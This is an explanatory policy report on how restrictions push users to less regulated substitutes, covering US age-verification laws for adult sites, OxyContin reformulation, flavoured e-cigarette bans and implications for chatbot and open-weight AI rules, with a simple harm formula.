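# When restricting one technology shifts users onto less regulated substitutes

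## What users do when a technology is restricted

Since 2023, twenty-five US states have passed laws that require pornography websites to verify that their visitors are adults. In response, Pornhub, the largest of these sites, blocked all visitors, including adults, in all but two of those states. Much of the viewing continued through tools that hide a visitor's location or on rival sites that ignored the law. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) estimated in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* that total time on adult sites fell by only about a tenth.

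A restriction is any law, court order or company decision that limits who may use a technology or what it may do. Displacement occurs when a restriction causes people to switch to another service or find a hidden route back to the same one. Lawmakers now face this problem with many restrictions, including Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, age limits on AI chatbots, and controls on AI models and the chips that run them. The amount of displacement varies considerably by case. Some users move, some stay because nobody enforces the rule, and some stop using the technology.

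### The four responses

Brown and colleagues divided the time people had spent on adult sites into four parts, according to what happened to it, and the same division works for other technologies. Suppose, for example, that a country bars under-18s from companion chatbots, which are AI chatbots people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Before the law, 100 sixteen-year-olds use them, 60 on a large app whose owner will obey it and 40 on a smaller one whose owner will not.

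The 40 users whose service does not apply the rule continue as before, without having to do anything or even know that a law exists. This is noncompliance. Of the 60 users on the large app, 25 get past the new check with a false birth date or an older sister's account. This is circumvention, since they still use the restricted service. Another 20 leave the large app, 15 for the smaller one and 5 for a foreign website, which is substitution. The last 15 stop using companion chatbots and do not turn up on any other service that anyone measures, which counts as cessation.

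Cessation is the hardest of the four responses to establish, because researchers infer it by ruling out the others. If 5 of those 15 users had begun confiding in a general-purpose chatbot that the researcher did not track, the study would record them as having stopped. Brown and colleagues guarded against this by tracking visits to more than 200,000 smaller adult sites as well as the leading ones. Real users may also combine responses, as when a teenager halves her time on one app and spends a little of the difference on another, so measuring hours of use is often better than counting users.

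### Leakage

Leakage is the share of the use a rule was meant to stop that continues through circumvention or substitution. In the invented case, the law aimed at all 100 teenagers and 45 of them continued in one of those two ways, so leakage is 45%. The 40 whose app ignored the law are counted separately, as a failure of enforcement. A study of only the large app's 60 users would put leakage at 45 out of 60, or 75%. A leakage figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which group it is a share of.

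Restrictions on physical goods can also lead people to substitutes. In *Bag leakage*, Taylor (2019) studied Californian bans on plastic carryout bags. The bans removed 40 million pounds of carryout bags, but shoppers bought 12 million more pounds of trash bags, which offset 30% of the reduction. Sales of small trash bags rose by 120%. This was partly because shoppers had been reusing 12% to 22% of the carryout bags for their rubbish and still needed bags for it after the bans. Chatbots and social networks also meet needs that remain after a restriction.

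A restricted service's own records are a poor guide to how users respond. The large app in the invented case had 60 registered users under 18 and now has none, because its records list the 25 who got past the check as adults. Total use among the 100 teenagers has fallen by 15. A regulator who relied on the app's records would conclude that the law had reduced use by 60, four times the actual fall.

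Platforms in Australia deactivated 4.7 million accounts in the first 30 days of the country's under-16 social media ban. Australia has about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 16, many with several accounts. Jo Orlando, who studies children's use of technology at Western Sydney University, pointed out in The Policymaker's *100 days of Australia's social media age restrictions* (2026) that nobody had counted the accounts that existed before the ban or those that children had opened since, so it was unclear how far participation had fallen. The effect on harm is even harder to determine, because it also depends on what the remaining users encounter on the services they end up using.

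### VPNs and age checks

Websites usually block users by location using the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Internet providers hold these addresses in batches that correspond roughly to places, so a website can look up where a request comes from and refuse those from Texas, for example. To get around the block, a user can install a virtual private network (VPN) app, which encrypts the traffic and sends it to a server that the VPN company runs in another state or country. That server passes the request on to the website and relays the answer back. The website receives the server's address and responds as if the user were in that place. Private browsing modes, such as Incognito in Google's Chrome, do not get around location blocks because they leave the address unchanged.

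A VPN can get around only rules that depend on the user's location, and not all of those. Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) noted in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* that moving an Apple or Google account to another country is much harder than opening a VPN connection and visiting a pornography site. People also use VPNs for reasons other than circumvention. In BMG Research's *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey of 2,299 UK children aged 11 to 17 commissioned by the British government, 30% of those who had ever used a VPN said they did so to keep their activity private, and 22% said they did so to reach age-restricted sites, apps or games. A rise in VPN downloads alone is therefore weak evidence of circumvention.

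Age assurance means any method of establishing or estimating a user's age. The simplest is self-declaration, in which the user ticks a box or types a birth date. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, does not accept self-declaration as "highly effective", the standard that British law sets for keeping children away from the most harmful content. Yet more children have come across self-declaration than stricter checks. In a BMG Research survey, 57% of children had come across a tick box, and 45% had come across at least one stricter check.

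Lueks and colleagues divide the stricter methods into four kinds:

- **Age verification** relies on official records. The user photographs a passport, or logs in to a bank that already knows the date of birth. It is accurate, but it shuts out people who have no papers, and many teenagers have none.
- **Age estimation** uses a machine-learning model to guess age from a face, a voice or a way of moving. Tests in 2024 by NIST, the US standards agency, found that even the best facial systems were off by around three to five years on average with teenagers, which is enough to take a 17-year-old for 20.
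- **Age inference** draws on the traces that a person's behaviour leaves on a service. It needs a lot of data, so it suits a social network better than a site that people visit without an account.
- **Parental control and consent** leaves the decision to a parent, who approves access in advance or on request.

A check's effectiveness depends on how long its result lasts as well as how accurate it is. If a site stores nothing and repeats the check at every visit, a helpful adult has to be present each time. If the phone or the account stores the result, an older friend who passes the check once can give the user access for a long time, and stronger cryptography does not prevent this. Lueks and colleagues conclude that people who take the check for someone else, VPNs, and adults who hand over their own devices limit what any method can achieve, so a check can make access harder but not impossible.

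### What "less regulated" can mean

People who leave a restricted service often choose the next one because it has fewer requirements. In the survey by BMG Research, 37% of children said they had deliberately picked a website, app or game because it had no age check. Such a service may also lack other safety features, such as parental controls, or have them but use few people or programs to find and remove harmful material.

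Sometimes a substitute is less regulated because the law does not cover it. Most of the US state laws cover only websites where at least a third of the content is pornographic, so they do not apply to a social network that carries some of the same material. Other services are covered, but the law is hard to enforce against them. XVideos and XNXX, Pornhub's two biggest rivals, did not check ages. Their owner has its headquarters in the Czech Republic, and when the first laws took effect it was uncertain whether an American state could sue a foreign firm. Pornhub's owner is Canadian, so being foreign does not by itself explain the difference. Brown and colleagues conjecture that Pornhub gave way because it was the best-known company in the business and wanted to avoid another public scandal. Florida and other states have since sued the two rivals.

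With AI, the substitute may be a model that no company operates. An ordinary chatbot runs on its company's servers, so the company can refuse requests, log conversations or close accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the trained numbers that turn an input into an answer, and run the model without its developer's servers. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed versions on ordinary computers. The model's developer then has no record of the conversations and cannot stop them.

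The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that users can remove safeguards more easily from an open-weight model than from a closed one, and that nobody can recall the weights after release. The report adds that hosting sites can delete their copies, which hinders casual users, but anyone who has already saved the file keeps it. It also notes that local copies have a legitimate use, since they let people work on sensitive data without sending it to a third party. Open-weight models are viable substitutes for closed ones, as the advanced ones are only several months behind the best closed models, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

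Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that if governments restrict access to AI and offer no supervised alternative, demand will move from channels that someone can audit to channels that nobody can, and the authorities will lose sight of the risk without reducing it much. Gomes does not measure this shift, and the supporting evidence is indirect. For example, in a 2025 survey by the consultancy Gartner, 69% of organisations suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This suggests that some employees get around their employers' bans, but the survey counts organisations, so a firm with one disobedient employee counts the same as a firm with a thousand, and the number of employees who obeyed is unknown.

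### Who restricts, and at which layer

States, courts and companies can all restrict a technology, and a single case may involve all three. In Texas, a federal judge suspended the state's age-check law on 1 September 2023. The suspension ended in November, and the state's attorney general sued Pornhub's owner the following February. In March 2024 Pornhub chose to block everyone in Texas, including adults, which the law did not require. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in June 2025, a ruling that weakens challenges to similar laws in other states, according to the legal-affairs site Lawfare.

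Whoever imposes it, a restriction has to act somewhere between the user and the content.

| Layer | How the restriction works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Service | The website or app checks ages or blocks places | VPNs, false ages, rival services |
| App store | The store withholds the app from some users | The same service in a web browser |
| Device | The operating system holds the user's age and passes it on | Devices that an adult has set up; sites that ignore the signal |
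| Network | Internet providers or search engines block or filter | VPNs, unless the provider blocks them too |
| Payment | Card companies refuse to handle the money | Free services that live on advertising |

The US state laws apply to the service itself and generally exempt internet providers, search engines and cloud hosts. Australia, by contrast, has required search engines and internet providers since December 2025 to apply age assurance to pornography and "high-impact violence", according to Lawfare. Michigan legislators proposed that internet providers monitor and block VPNs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes the plan. In August 2026 the British government confirmed that it does not plan to ban VPNs or put an age limit on them (Internet Society, *UK Government Confirms It Will Not Restrict VPNs*, 2026).

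Germany requires operating system makers and app markets to build in parental controls, and a California bill requires operating systems to collect the user's age at registration. Brown and colleagues see a clear advantage in checking age on the device, because the phone would send its age signal even if the user were on a VPN. But this would not stop people from moving to sites that ignore the signal, so moving the check to the device mostly changes which of the four responses users choose. Lueks and colleagues warn that strict requirements of this kind could also endanger open-source operating systems.

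Anyone who writes rules for AI faces two questions. Before a rule takes effect, how can they estimate how many users it will displace, by what route, and to what substitutes? Once it is in force, what data and comparisons can detect the displacement, when the restricted service's figures don't capture it and models run on private laptops send usage data to no one?

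## When switching undoes a restriction

A restriction can reduce harm even when many users switch to a substitute. If half the users of a harmful service move to an equally harmful one and the rest stop, total harm falls by half. But if a quarter move to a service ten times as harmful and the rest stop, total harm more than doubles. Judging a restriction therefore requires knowing both the share of use that moves and how harmful that use is on the substitute compared with the original.

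### Why some users move and others do not

People switch most readily to something that does nearly the same job. A visitor to a pornography site can find similar videos elsewhere within seconds, but someone who has told a companion chatbot about their work and family for a year won't find that history on a rival app. A substitute may also serve only part of the old purpose, as when Californian shoppers bought trash bags to line their bins after the carryout bag bans.

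Users who switch also spend money or time, or take on risk. Heroin is chemically similar to prescription painkillers, but Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) point out in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* that this alone does not make painkiller users switch, because they would have to obtain and use an illegal drug. Switching between most websites or chatbots takes a few minutes, though a paying customer may also lose a subscription or saved work.

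People who already use both services, which economists call multi-homing, can switch with almost no effort. A teenager with two video apps on her phone can spend more time on one when the other is restricted.

Whether people switch social networks also depends heavily on their friends. A teenager barred from one network gains little from a rival where she knows nobody, but she has a strong reason to follow if most of her class moves there. The same rule could therefore cause almost no substitution or a mass move, depending on whether enough friends switch at once. This matters a great deal for Australia's under-16 ban. People mostly use pornography sites and chatbots alone, so they can switch without waiting for anyone else.

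### The diversion ratio

Competition authorities measure substitution when they review mergers. Suppose a cola maker raises its price and loses 100 sales, of which 40 go to a rival cola. The share that goes to the rival, 40%, is called the diversion ratio. If the two companies merged, the combined company would keep those 40 sales, so it would have more reason to raise the price. The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission explain this use of the ratio in their 2010 Horizontal Merger Guidelines, which Collins (2023) reprints in *Merger Antitrust Law*.

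For a restriction, the diversion ratio is the share of the restricted service's lost use that a given substitute gains. In the invented companion chatbot case, the large app lost 35 of its 60 teenage users. The smaller app gained 15 of them, a diversion ratio of 43%, and the foreign website gained 5, a ratio of 14%. The 25 teenagers who got past the age check count towards leakage but not towards the diversion ratio, because the app never lost them.

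A diversion ratio from a merger case may not apply to a ban. A small price rise drives away the customers who cared least about the product, while a ban also drives out the most attached, who may look harder for a replacement or be less willing to accept one. An estimate of diversion made before an AI rule takes effect, for example from how users reacted to a price change, has to allow for this difference.

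### The harm test

Let Q be the use that the restricted service loses, in hours for example, and let h_r be the harm that each hour did there. Ending that use prevents harm of Q × h_r. But a share d of the hours moves to a substitute, where each hour does harm h_s, and this adds harm of Q × d × h_s. The total change is:

change in harm = Q × (d × h_s − h_r)

A negative result means harm has fallen. The rule backfires when d is greater than h_r / h_s. Q does not appear in that condition, so the size of the restricted service affects how much harm the rule prevents or causes, but not whether it backfires.

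Suppose a rule removes 100 hours of use that did 1 unit of harm each, and the substitute is three times as harmful per hour. If a quarter of the hours move to the substitute, harm changes by 100 × (0.25 × 3 − 1) = −25 units. If half move, harm rises by 50 units. The break-even point is d = 1/3, where d is the share of hours that move. If the substitute is no more harmful than the original, the break-even point is at least 1, so harm can rise only if people spend more hours on the substitute than the rule removed.

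Where there are several substitutes, each has its own diversion ratio and its own harm, and even one that attracts few users can determine whether a restriction reduces harm overall. Suppose that in the chatbot case the smaller app is as harmful as the large one, at 1 unit per user, and the foreign website is five times as harmful. The 35 users who left the large app had suffered 35 units of harm there. Afterwards, the 15 on the smaller app suffer 15 units and the 5 on the foreign website suffer 25, a total of 40. The rule has increased total harm to this group, although 15 of the 35 stopped altogether and only 5 went to the foreign website.

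Circumvention can also add harm. A 15-year-old who enters a false birth date may get the adult version of an app, without the limits on content and contact that protect teenage accounts. If C hours continue in this way and the harm per hour rises from h_r to h_c, the rule adds C × (h_c − h_r) to total harm. Suppose that in the first example another 40 hours continue under false ages and their harm per hour rises from 1 to 1.5. This adds 20 units, and the net fall in harm shrinks from 25 to 5. If the harm per hour rises to 1.75 instead, this adds 30 units, and the rule increases total harm by 5 even though substitution alone was below the break-even point.

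### OxyContin and heroin

The best-known case in which substitution cancelled the benefit of a restriction is that of OxyContin, a painkiller made by Purdue Pharma. The pill releases the opioid oxycodone over 12 hours, but users who crushed it got the whole dose at once. In 2010 Purdue introduced a version that was hard to crush or dissolve, and that August it stopped shipping the old one. Patients who swallowed the pill whole could use it as before. Between 2010 and 2014, misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40%, but heroin deaths rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people.

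The timing alone does not prove a connection, because states were also closing clinics that handed out opioids freely and had begun to monitor prescriptions. The new pill reached the whole country at once, so no unaffected state could serve as a comparison. Alpert and colleagues instead compared states by their rates of OxyContin misuse in surveys from 2004 to 2009, which ranged from 0.26% of people in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the new pill pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where misuse had been highest.

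Before 2010, OxyContin misuse was almost uncorrelated with heroin deaths across states. From 2011, heroin deaths rose faster in the states with more misuse. For every percentage point that the reformulated pill cut misuse, there were 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. The result held when the researchers left out Florida, which was closing its pill clinics at the time. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise, which suggests that the cause was specific to OxyContin. The researchers attribute up to 80% of the growth in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013 to the reformulation, but this figure requires extrapolating to a hypothetical state with no OxyContin misuse.

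Alpert and colleagues found no net effect on total overdose deaths up to 2013, though their estimates were imprecise. Heroin is much deadlier than OxyContin, so a modest amount of switching could cancel the gain. In a survey of 153 OxyContin users that they cite, 33% had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of those had chosen heroin, or about 23% of the whole sample.

They could not measure heroin use state by state, so they cannot tell whether a few people switched and a large share of them died, or many switched and a smaller share died. In the formula, they estimated the effect of d × h_s without knowing d or h_s separately. Heroin treatment admissions suggest that a substantial number had switched. In 2012, each additional percentage point of earlier OxyContin misuse was associated with about 51 more admissions and 1.7 more deaths per 100,000 people.

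The harm from a substitute can also change after people switch to it. Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, followed the same states to 2017, by which time dealers were mixing fentanyl, a far stronger synthetic opioid, into heroin and other drugs. They estimate that the reformulation added 1.7 overdose deaths per 100,000 people in 2013 and 11.6 in 2017, more than doubling the rate they would otherwise have expected. Deaths involving cocaine also rose, mostly those that involved synthetic opioids as well. Some of the people who died may never have misused OxyContin, so a calculation that followed only its former users would miss them.

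In an American Economic Association article, Alpert had cautioned that the new pill might eventually help by reducing the number of people who start misusing opioids. Powell and Pacula looked for this effect among people entering treatment for the first time, but their numbers rose faster in states where misuse had previously been higher.

Researchers disagree about whether the reformulation caused the move to heroin. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* describes the evidence as mixed and cites research that dates the switch to before 2010. Alpert and colleagues acknowledge that heroin deaths had begun to rise slightly in 2007, but an earlier start does not explain why the trend changed so sharply after 2010, mainly in the states with the most OxyContin misuse. Evans, Lieber and Power reached much the same conclusion as Alpert and colleagues in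 *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, which measured states' exposure by their oxycodone supply instead of by surveys of misuse.

### Flavoured e-cigarettes and cigarettes

Many US states and cities limit the sale of flavoured e-cigarettes because flavours appeal to teenagers. Users who can no longer buy them can switch to unflavoured e-cigarettes, which are about as harmful, or to ordinary cigarettes, which are more harmful. Friedman, Liber and colleagues (2026), in *E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions’ Effects on Tobacco Product Sales*, matched these rules to shop sales from January 2018 to March 2023. E-cigarette sales fell substantially, but shops sold 11 to 15 more cigarettes for every 0.7-millilitre pod of vaping liquid they no longer sold. Sales also rose for some cigarette brands that underage smokers particularly favour.

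Whether 11 cigarettes are worse than one pod depends on how harmful vaping is. In a survey of experts, the average estimate was that vaping reduces healthy life expectancy 37% as much as smoking does, and the median was 25%. If a pod lasts a vaper as long as a pack of 20 lasts a smoker, one pod does about as much harm as 7 cigarettes, using the average estimate. The sales figures would then mean that the rules increased harm.

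Survey data on young adults also show this pattern. In *Flavored E-Cigarette Sales Restrictions and Young Adult Tobacco Use*, Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre (2024) used answers from 376,963 Americans aged 18 to 29. They compared changes in states that restricted flavours with changes in states that did not, a method known as difference-in-differences. Relative to states without restrictions, daily vaping fell by 3.6 percentage points and daily smoking rose by 2.2. That is 0.61 more daily smokers for each fewer daily vaper, or 0.88 when they weighted the answers to match the population.

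If vaping does 37% or 25% of the harm of smoking, as the expert estimates suggest, the break-even point is 0.37 or 0.25. Both survey results are well above these. At the 37% estimate, for every 100 fewer daily vapers, the rules removed harm equal to that of 37 smokers and added the harm of at least 61.

The estimates are imprecise, however. If the true fall in vaping were at the top of its 95% confidence interval and the true rise in smoking at the bottom, the ratio would be only 0.20, below both break-even points. The survey also sampled different people each year, so the additional smokers may not have been vapers who switched. Some may have been smokers who would otherwise have used flavoured e-cigarettes to quit.

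The response also differed by age. *State E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions and Tobacco Product Use in Youths and Adults* reports less vaping among adults aged 25 and over, but more smoking only among high school students and 18-to-24-year-olds. These results varied by state and year. A flavour limit may therefore harm one age group and help another. One study reviewed in *Toxicity and Appeal of Flavoured E-Cigarettes and Flavour Ban Outcomes* found that bans roughly halved the rate at which 18-to-24-year-olds took up vaping but had no clear effect on adolescents, probably because they were buying illegally.

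In *Restricting Sales of Flavored Nicotine Vaping Products*, Davis, Friedman and Pesko (2026) found a similar pattern in Canada, where only some provinces had restricted flavours. In convenience stores and petrol stations in those provinces, sales of flavours such as fruit almost disappeared, while sales of tobacco-flavoured and unflavoured products rose by 123%. Many vapers therefore seem to have moved to the nearest legal product. Total vape sales fell by an estimated 29.5%, although this was not statistically significant, and cigarette sales rose by 9.6%.

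Davis and colleagues estimated how much nicotine people absorbed. Nicotine from vaping fell by 2.7 to 10.6 milligrams per person per month, and nicotine from smoking rose by 5.5 to 11.0, so total nicotine use may not have fallen. Their vaping data covered only about 7% of the Canadian market, and none of the figures include illegal sales. Cigarette sales in the two groups of provinces had not moved quite in parallel before the rules, which makes the estimated 9.6% rise less certain. An alternative method that matched the earlier trends better gave a rise of 21.5%.

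The result was different in Massachusetts, which restricted menthol cigarettes along with flavoured e-cigarettes. Smokers could still buy menthols in neighbouring states, but sales across Massachusetts and its neighbours fell by a net 2.32 million packs a month in the first year, according to a study cited by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which supports such bans. Smokers who switched one for one to ordinary cigarettes, the obvious substitute, did not undo the gain because ordinary cigarettes are about as harmful as menthols.

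### Why crime often does not move

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, tested the common criticism that better locks or cameras only push burglars into the next street. They reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes a particular crime harder to commit in a particular place. These evaluations contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved, and 26% of them showed signs of displacement. They found the opposite in 27%, where crime also fell in places or categories that the measure did not cover, an effect criminologists call diffusion of benefits.

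These percentages are shares of observations, not of crimes, so they do not show how much crime moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guidance for police, says that when displacement occurs, it tends to be smaller than the reduction in crime. It also advises readers to treat the percentages as a rough guide, because the reviewers recorded only whether each result was "consistent with" displacement. About half of the more than 200 evaluations that Guerette and Bowers started with did not examine displacement. Criminologists use the displacement quotient to measure the size of displacement.

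Many crimes depend on an easy opportunity. A thief who knows one car park well would have to learn the layout and risks of another, and may not bother. Offenders may also avoid the whole area because they don't know where the cameras stop. This diffusion of benefits makes d negative in the formula. If d is −0.1 in the first example, harm falls by 130, which is more than the restricted service had caused. Something similar could happen online if a teenager lost interest in rival networks after her friends left the main one.

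Displacement was severe in the opioid case because users were dependent on the drug and a deadlier one could meet the same need. The opioid and e-cigarette cases both involve addictive products, so they may overstate the displacement from restricting an app that people use out of habit or boredom. After restrictions on carryout bags, shoppers replaced only 30% of the plastic by weight, although the same shops sold trash bags.

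### Where the formula is hard to apply

The harm per unit is often unknown. Experts still disagree about the estimates for vaping, even though these rest on decades of research into smoking. There is far less evidence on the harm of an hour with a companion chatbot, or on how much worse an unmoderated one is. But a regulator who knows only the diversion ratio, d, can still calculate that the substitute would have to be 1/d times as harmful per unit to cancel the gain. If a quarter of the use moves, the substitute would have to be four times as harmful. For the plastic bags, a pound of trash bags would have to do 3.3 times the damage of a pound of carryout bags.

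Averages can mislead when harm differs between users. Suppose 100 people use a service. Ninety of them suffer 0.5 units of harm each, and the other 10, who are more vulnerable, suffer 5.5 each. The average is 1, as in the first example. A rule closes the service, and 25 users move to a substitute that harms each of them three times as much. If all 10 vulnerable users are among the 25, total harm rises from 100 to 187.5. If none of them are, it falls to 37.5. The formula gives 75 in both cases because it uses the average.

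The most vulnerable users may also be the most determined to keep going, in which case an average across all users would make the rule look better than it is. To find out, researchers would have to follow individual users, or at least separate groups of them, from one service to the next.

The formula also leaves out any good the restricted service did. A lonely teenager with nobody else to confide in may be better off talking to a chatbot. If so, her h_r is negative, and harm rises if the rule makes her stop, even if she never moves to a substitute.

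## Age checks on adult sites and where the viewing went

The US age-check laws make a good natural experiment because they took effect in different states at different times and the largest adult sites reacted differently. Louisiana's law came first, in January 2023, and 24 other states followed over the next three years. Pornhub usually blocked a state within a few days of its law taking effect. In May 2023, for example, people in Utah lost access to Pornhub but could still use XVideos and XNXX, while people in states without a law kept access to all three.

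### What the browsing records showed

Brown and colleagues used records from Comscore, a media audience measurement company whose panellists install a program that logs their browsing, typically in return for something such as free software. The records covered 554,866 computers, phones and tablets between January 2022 and December 2024, though people joined and left the panel throughout. Comscore determines panellists' locations from the details they registered, not from their IP addresses. A Texan's visit to Pornhub therefore counted as coming from Texas even if a VPN made it seem to come from California.

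The analysis covered 14 states that Pornhub had blocked by November 2024, plus Louisiana, where the site checked ages instead. For each state, the researchers followed devices from 16 weeks before the block to 8 weeks after it. They used difference-in-differences to compare these devices with others in states that had no block during that time.

In the second month after a block, panellists spent 0.76 fewer minutes per device per week on Pornhub than they otherwise would have, a 54% fall from 1.40 minutes. They spent 0.32 more minutes on XVideos and 0.16 more on XNXX. Total time on adult sites fell by 0.50 minutes, or 8%, from 6.34. The averages are low because two thirds of the devices never visited an adult site. Among those that did, the heaviest third averaged 37 minutes a week.

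In the first month, total time fell by only about 3%. Eight weeks is too short to tell whether the drop would have kept growing or users would have returned.

### Where the 4.68 minutes went

To separate the four responses, Brown and colleagues looked at the 25 most-used adult sites, which accounted for about three quarters of viewing time. Before the blocks, panellists in the affected states spent an average of 4.68 minutes a week on these sites. Of this, 2.39 minutes went to sites that restricted access in some way (1.40 to Pornhub and 0.99 to others), and 2.29 went to sites that imposed no restriction (0.97 to XVideos, 0.78 to XNXX and 0.54 to others).

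Viewing time on the restricted sites fell by 0.98 minutes, from 2.39 to 1.41. The researchers counted the remaining 1.41 minutes as circumvention, because viewing would have fallen to zero if nobody had got round the restrictions. They counted the 0.49 minutes gained by sites without restrictions as substitution, and nearly all of it went to XVideos and XNXX. The other 0.49 minutes disappeared from the 25 sites, and the researchers found no sign that it had moved to smaller adult sites.

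| What happened to the time | Minutes a week | Share of all 4.68 minutes | Share of the 2.39 minutes on restricted sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncompliance | 2.29 | 49% | not applicable |
| Circumvention | 1.41 | 30% | 59% |
| Substitution | 0.49 | 10% | 21% |
| Cessation | 0.49 | 10% | 21% |

Half of the time that restricted sites lost went to unrestricted ones, a diversion ratio of 50%. About a third of the lost time went to XVideos and about a sixth to XNXX. Leakage, which also includes circumvention, was 1.90 minutes, or about 80% of the 2.39 minutes spent on restricted sites and 41% of the total 4.68 minutes.

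Weak enforcement therefore preserved more viewing than VPNs did. If every site had applied the laws, some of the 2.29 minutes of viewing on unrestricted sites would presumably have ended. The American data cannot show how much, because users might then have gone to the thousands of smaller sites that they previously had no reason to try.

The 80% figure also reflects a block that applied to everyone. Legislators wanted to keep minors out, but every panellist was an adult, so they had not set out to stop most of the viewing that continued.

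### How much of it was really circumvention

Comscore does not record whether a panellist is using a VPN, so Brown and colleagues inferred VPN use from the time people still spent on restricted sites. Some of that time may have other explanations. A panellist might have opened Pornhub, read the notice about the block and left. Comscore's market areas also sometimes cross state borders, so the researchers may have assigned some devices to a blocked state when their owners lived in a neighbouring one.

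The researchers tested whether the remaining Pornhub time came from accidental visits or misplaced devices. Accidental visits to the blocked page should have become rarer as people learned about the law, but time spent on Pornhub did not keep falling. When the researchers kept only market areas with more than 80% of their population in one state, Pornhub time fell by 60% instead of 54%. Misplaced devices may therefore explain a little of the remaining time, but not most of it.

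The figure for the other restricted sites is less secure. Time on Pornhub fell by more than half, but time on these sites fell by only 22%, or 0.22 of 0.99 minutes. Some of them let adults in after an age check, and the researchers counted this lawful use as circumvention too. By the researchers' own figures, Pornhub accounted for 59% of time on restricted sites, which weakens their argument that this hardly matters because Pornhub accounts for the vast majority. They also decided which sites were compliant partly by visiting them in May 2026, so a site that began checking ages in 2025 could count as restricted in 2023, when anyone could still use it.

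In the extreme case, where none of the 0.77 minutes left on these other sites was circumvention, circumvention would be 0.64 minutes, or 14% of all the time instead of 30%. Leakage would fall from 80% to 70% if the 0.77 minutes were removed from both leakage and the total it is a share of. The true figure probably lies between the two. The estimates of substitution and cessation would not change, because they do not depend on why people remained on the restricted sites.

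Brown and colleagues also could not see private browsing. This would distort the results only if the blocks led people to start or stop browsing privately, and private browsing would not have gotten them past the blocks. As an indirect check, they looked at use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine people choose for privacy, and found no increase. But people who always browse privately may respond differently from those the panel captured. Computers made up 87% of the devices in the sample, whereas Pornhub reports that 92% of its US visits come from mobile devices.

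The cessation figure covers only sites that Comscore classes as adult, which leaves out Reddit, OnlyFans and social networks. Panellists in the blocked states spent more time on TikTok and Reddit after the blocks, though the estimates are imprecise. Even if all the extra time on TikTok, Reddit and X had been spent on pornography, it would account for less than half of the drop.

### Searches, traffic and a purge of videos

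Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, studied the same laws using Google Trends, which reports how often people in a state search for a term relative to other times. They compared each state that passed a law with a weighted mix of states without such laws. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest site that complied had fallen by 51%, searches for the largest site that did not comply had risen by 48.1%, and searches for VPN services had risen by 23.6%.

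The 48% rise does not offset the 51% fall, because the rival started from a smaller base. In the Comscore data, Pornhub lost 0.76 minutes (54%), while XVideos gained 0.32 minutes (33%). Searches are also an indirect measure of viewing. Lang and colleagues found that searches for the two sites closely followed visits between 2020 and 2025, but a person who has bookmarked a site does not need to search for it.

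The direction of these changes is more certain than their size. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, a preprint of the same study, reported a 34.2% rise in VPN searches and a 46.6% fall in searches for the compliant site. The authors reran the analysis with thousands of combinations of method and comparison states, and the results kept the direction they had predicted in advance.

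In *Unintended Consequences of Age Verification Laws* (2025), Ford, chief economist of the Phoenix Center, a policy institute, tracked weekly searches for "VPN" and "free porn". Searches for "VPN" rose by about 47% in the week that Pornhub blocked a state and stayed unusually high for about 20 weeks. Searches for "free porn" rose by about 30% and remained about 25% higher, with no sign of fading.

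People may have kept using VPNs after searches for them faded. Someone who has installed a VPN has no reason to search for one again, whereas people look for videos repeatedly. Neither search trend measures how many people switched. Google also assigns searches to states by IP address, so it may not count a search in the user's actual state when their VPN is on.

Brown and colleagues review two more studies that found similar shifts. Spencer (2025), in *Age Verification Laws, Firm Responses, and Porn Consumption*, also used Google data and found less interest in compliant sites and more in their noncompliant competitors. Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You 18?*, measured visits to 24 adult sites in five states with laws and ten without. Visitors moved from compliant to noncompliant sites, and total visits fell. The fall in total visits agrees with the Comscore result that some viewing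 stopped, and it comes from a separate source of data.

Pornhub had earlier imposed a restriction on itself. After a *New York Times* column in December 2020 about videos of child sexual abuse on the site, it removed every video whose uploader it had not verified. Madio and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Content Moderation in Search Markets*, found that traffic moved from Pornhub to competing sites, even though everyone could still visit Pornhub. A VPN could not bring the deleted videos back, so people who wanted them had to go elsewhere or do without.

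Compliance with the state laws appears poor well beyond the largest sites. Researchers at Georgia Tech scanned websites for age-check providers and found them on more than 1,500 sites in both Georgia and Texas, but concluded that few of the sites that describe themselves as mainly adult were complying. Their count is a minimum because their software could miss checks that appear only after login.

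Researchers also found age-check providers on more than 500 sites in New York, which does not require the checks. Most of those sites appear to fall under the laws of other states. Some companies evidently found it easier to check everyone than to treat states differently, so a state law can restrict use in other states as well as shift use to them.

### What the American studies cannot say about minors

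None of these studies observed minors, the group the laws were meant to protect. Comscore does not collect data on minors' devices, and Google Trends does not report searchers' ages. Brown and colleagues looked for indirect signs instead and found two, which point in opposite directions.

Adults aged 18 to 24 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because they used VPNs more. If 16-year-olds browse much as 20-year-olds do, this suggests that the laws affected teenagers less than the average adult. But viewing on home computers fell more in households with children than in those without. Children probably do some of the viewing on a family computer, so the larger drop suggests that they were more likely to stop. Both differences were statistically significant, but drawing conclusions about minors from either requires a guess about whose viewing reflects theirs. The researchers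 call the evidence inconclusive.

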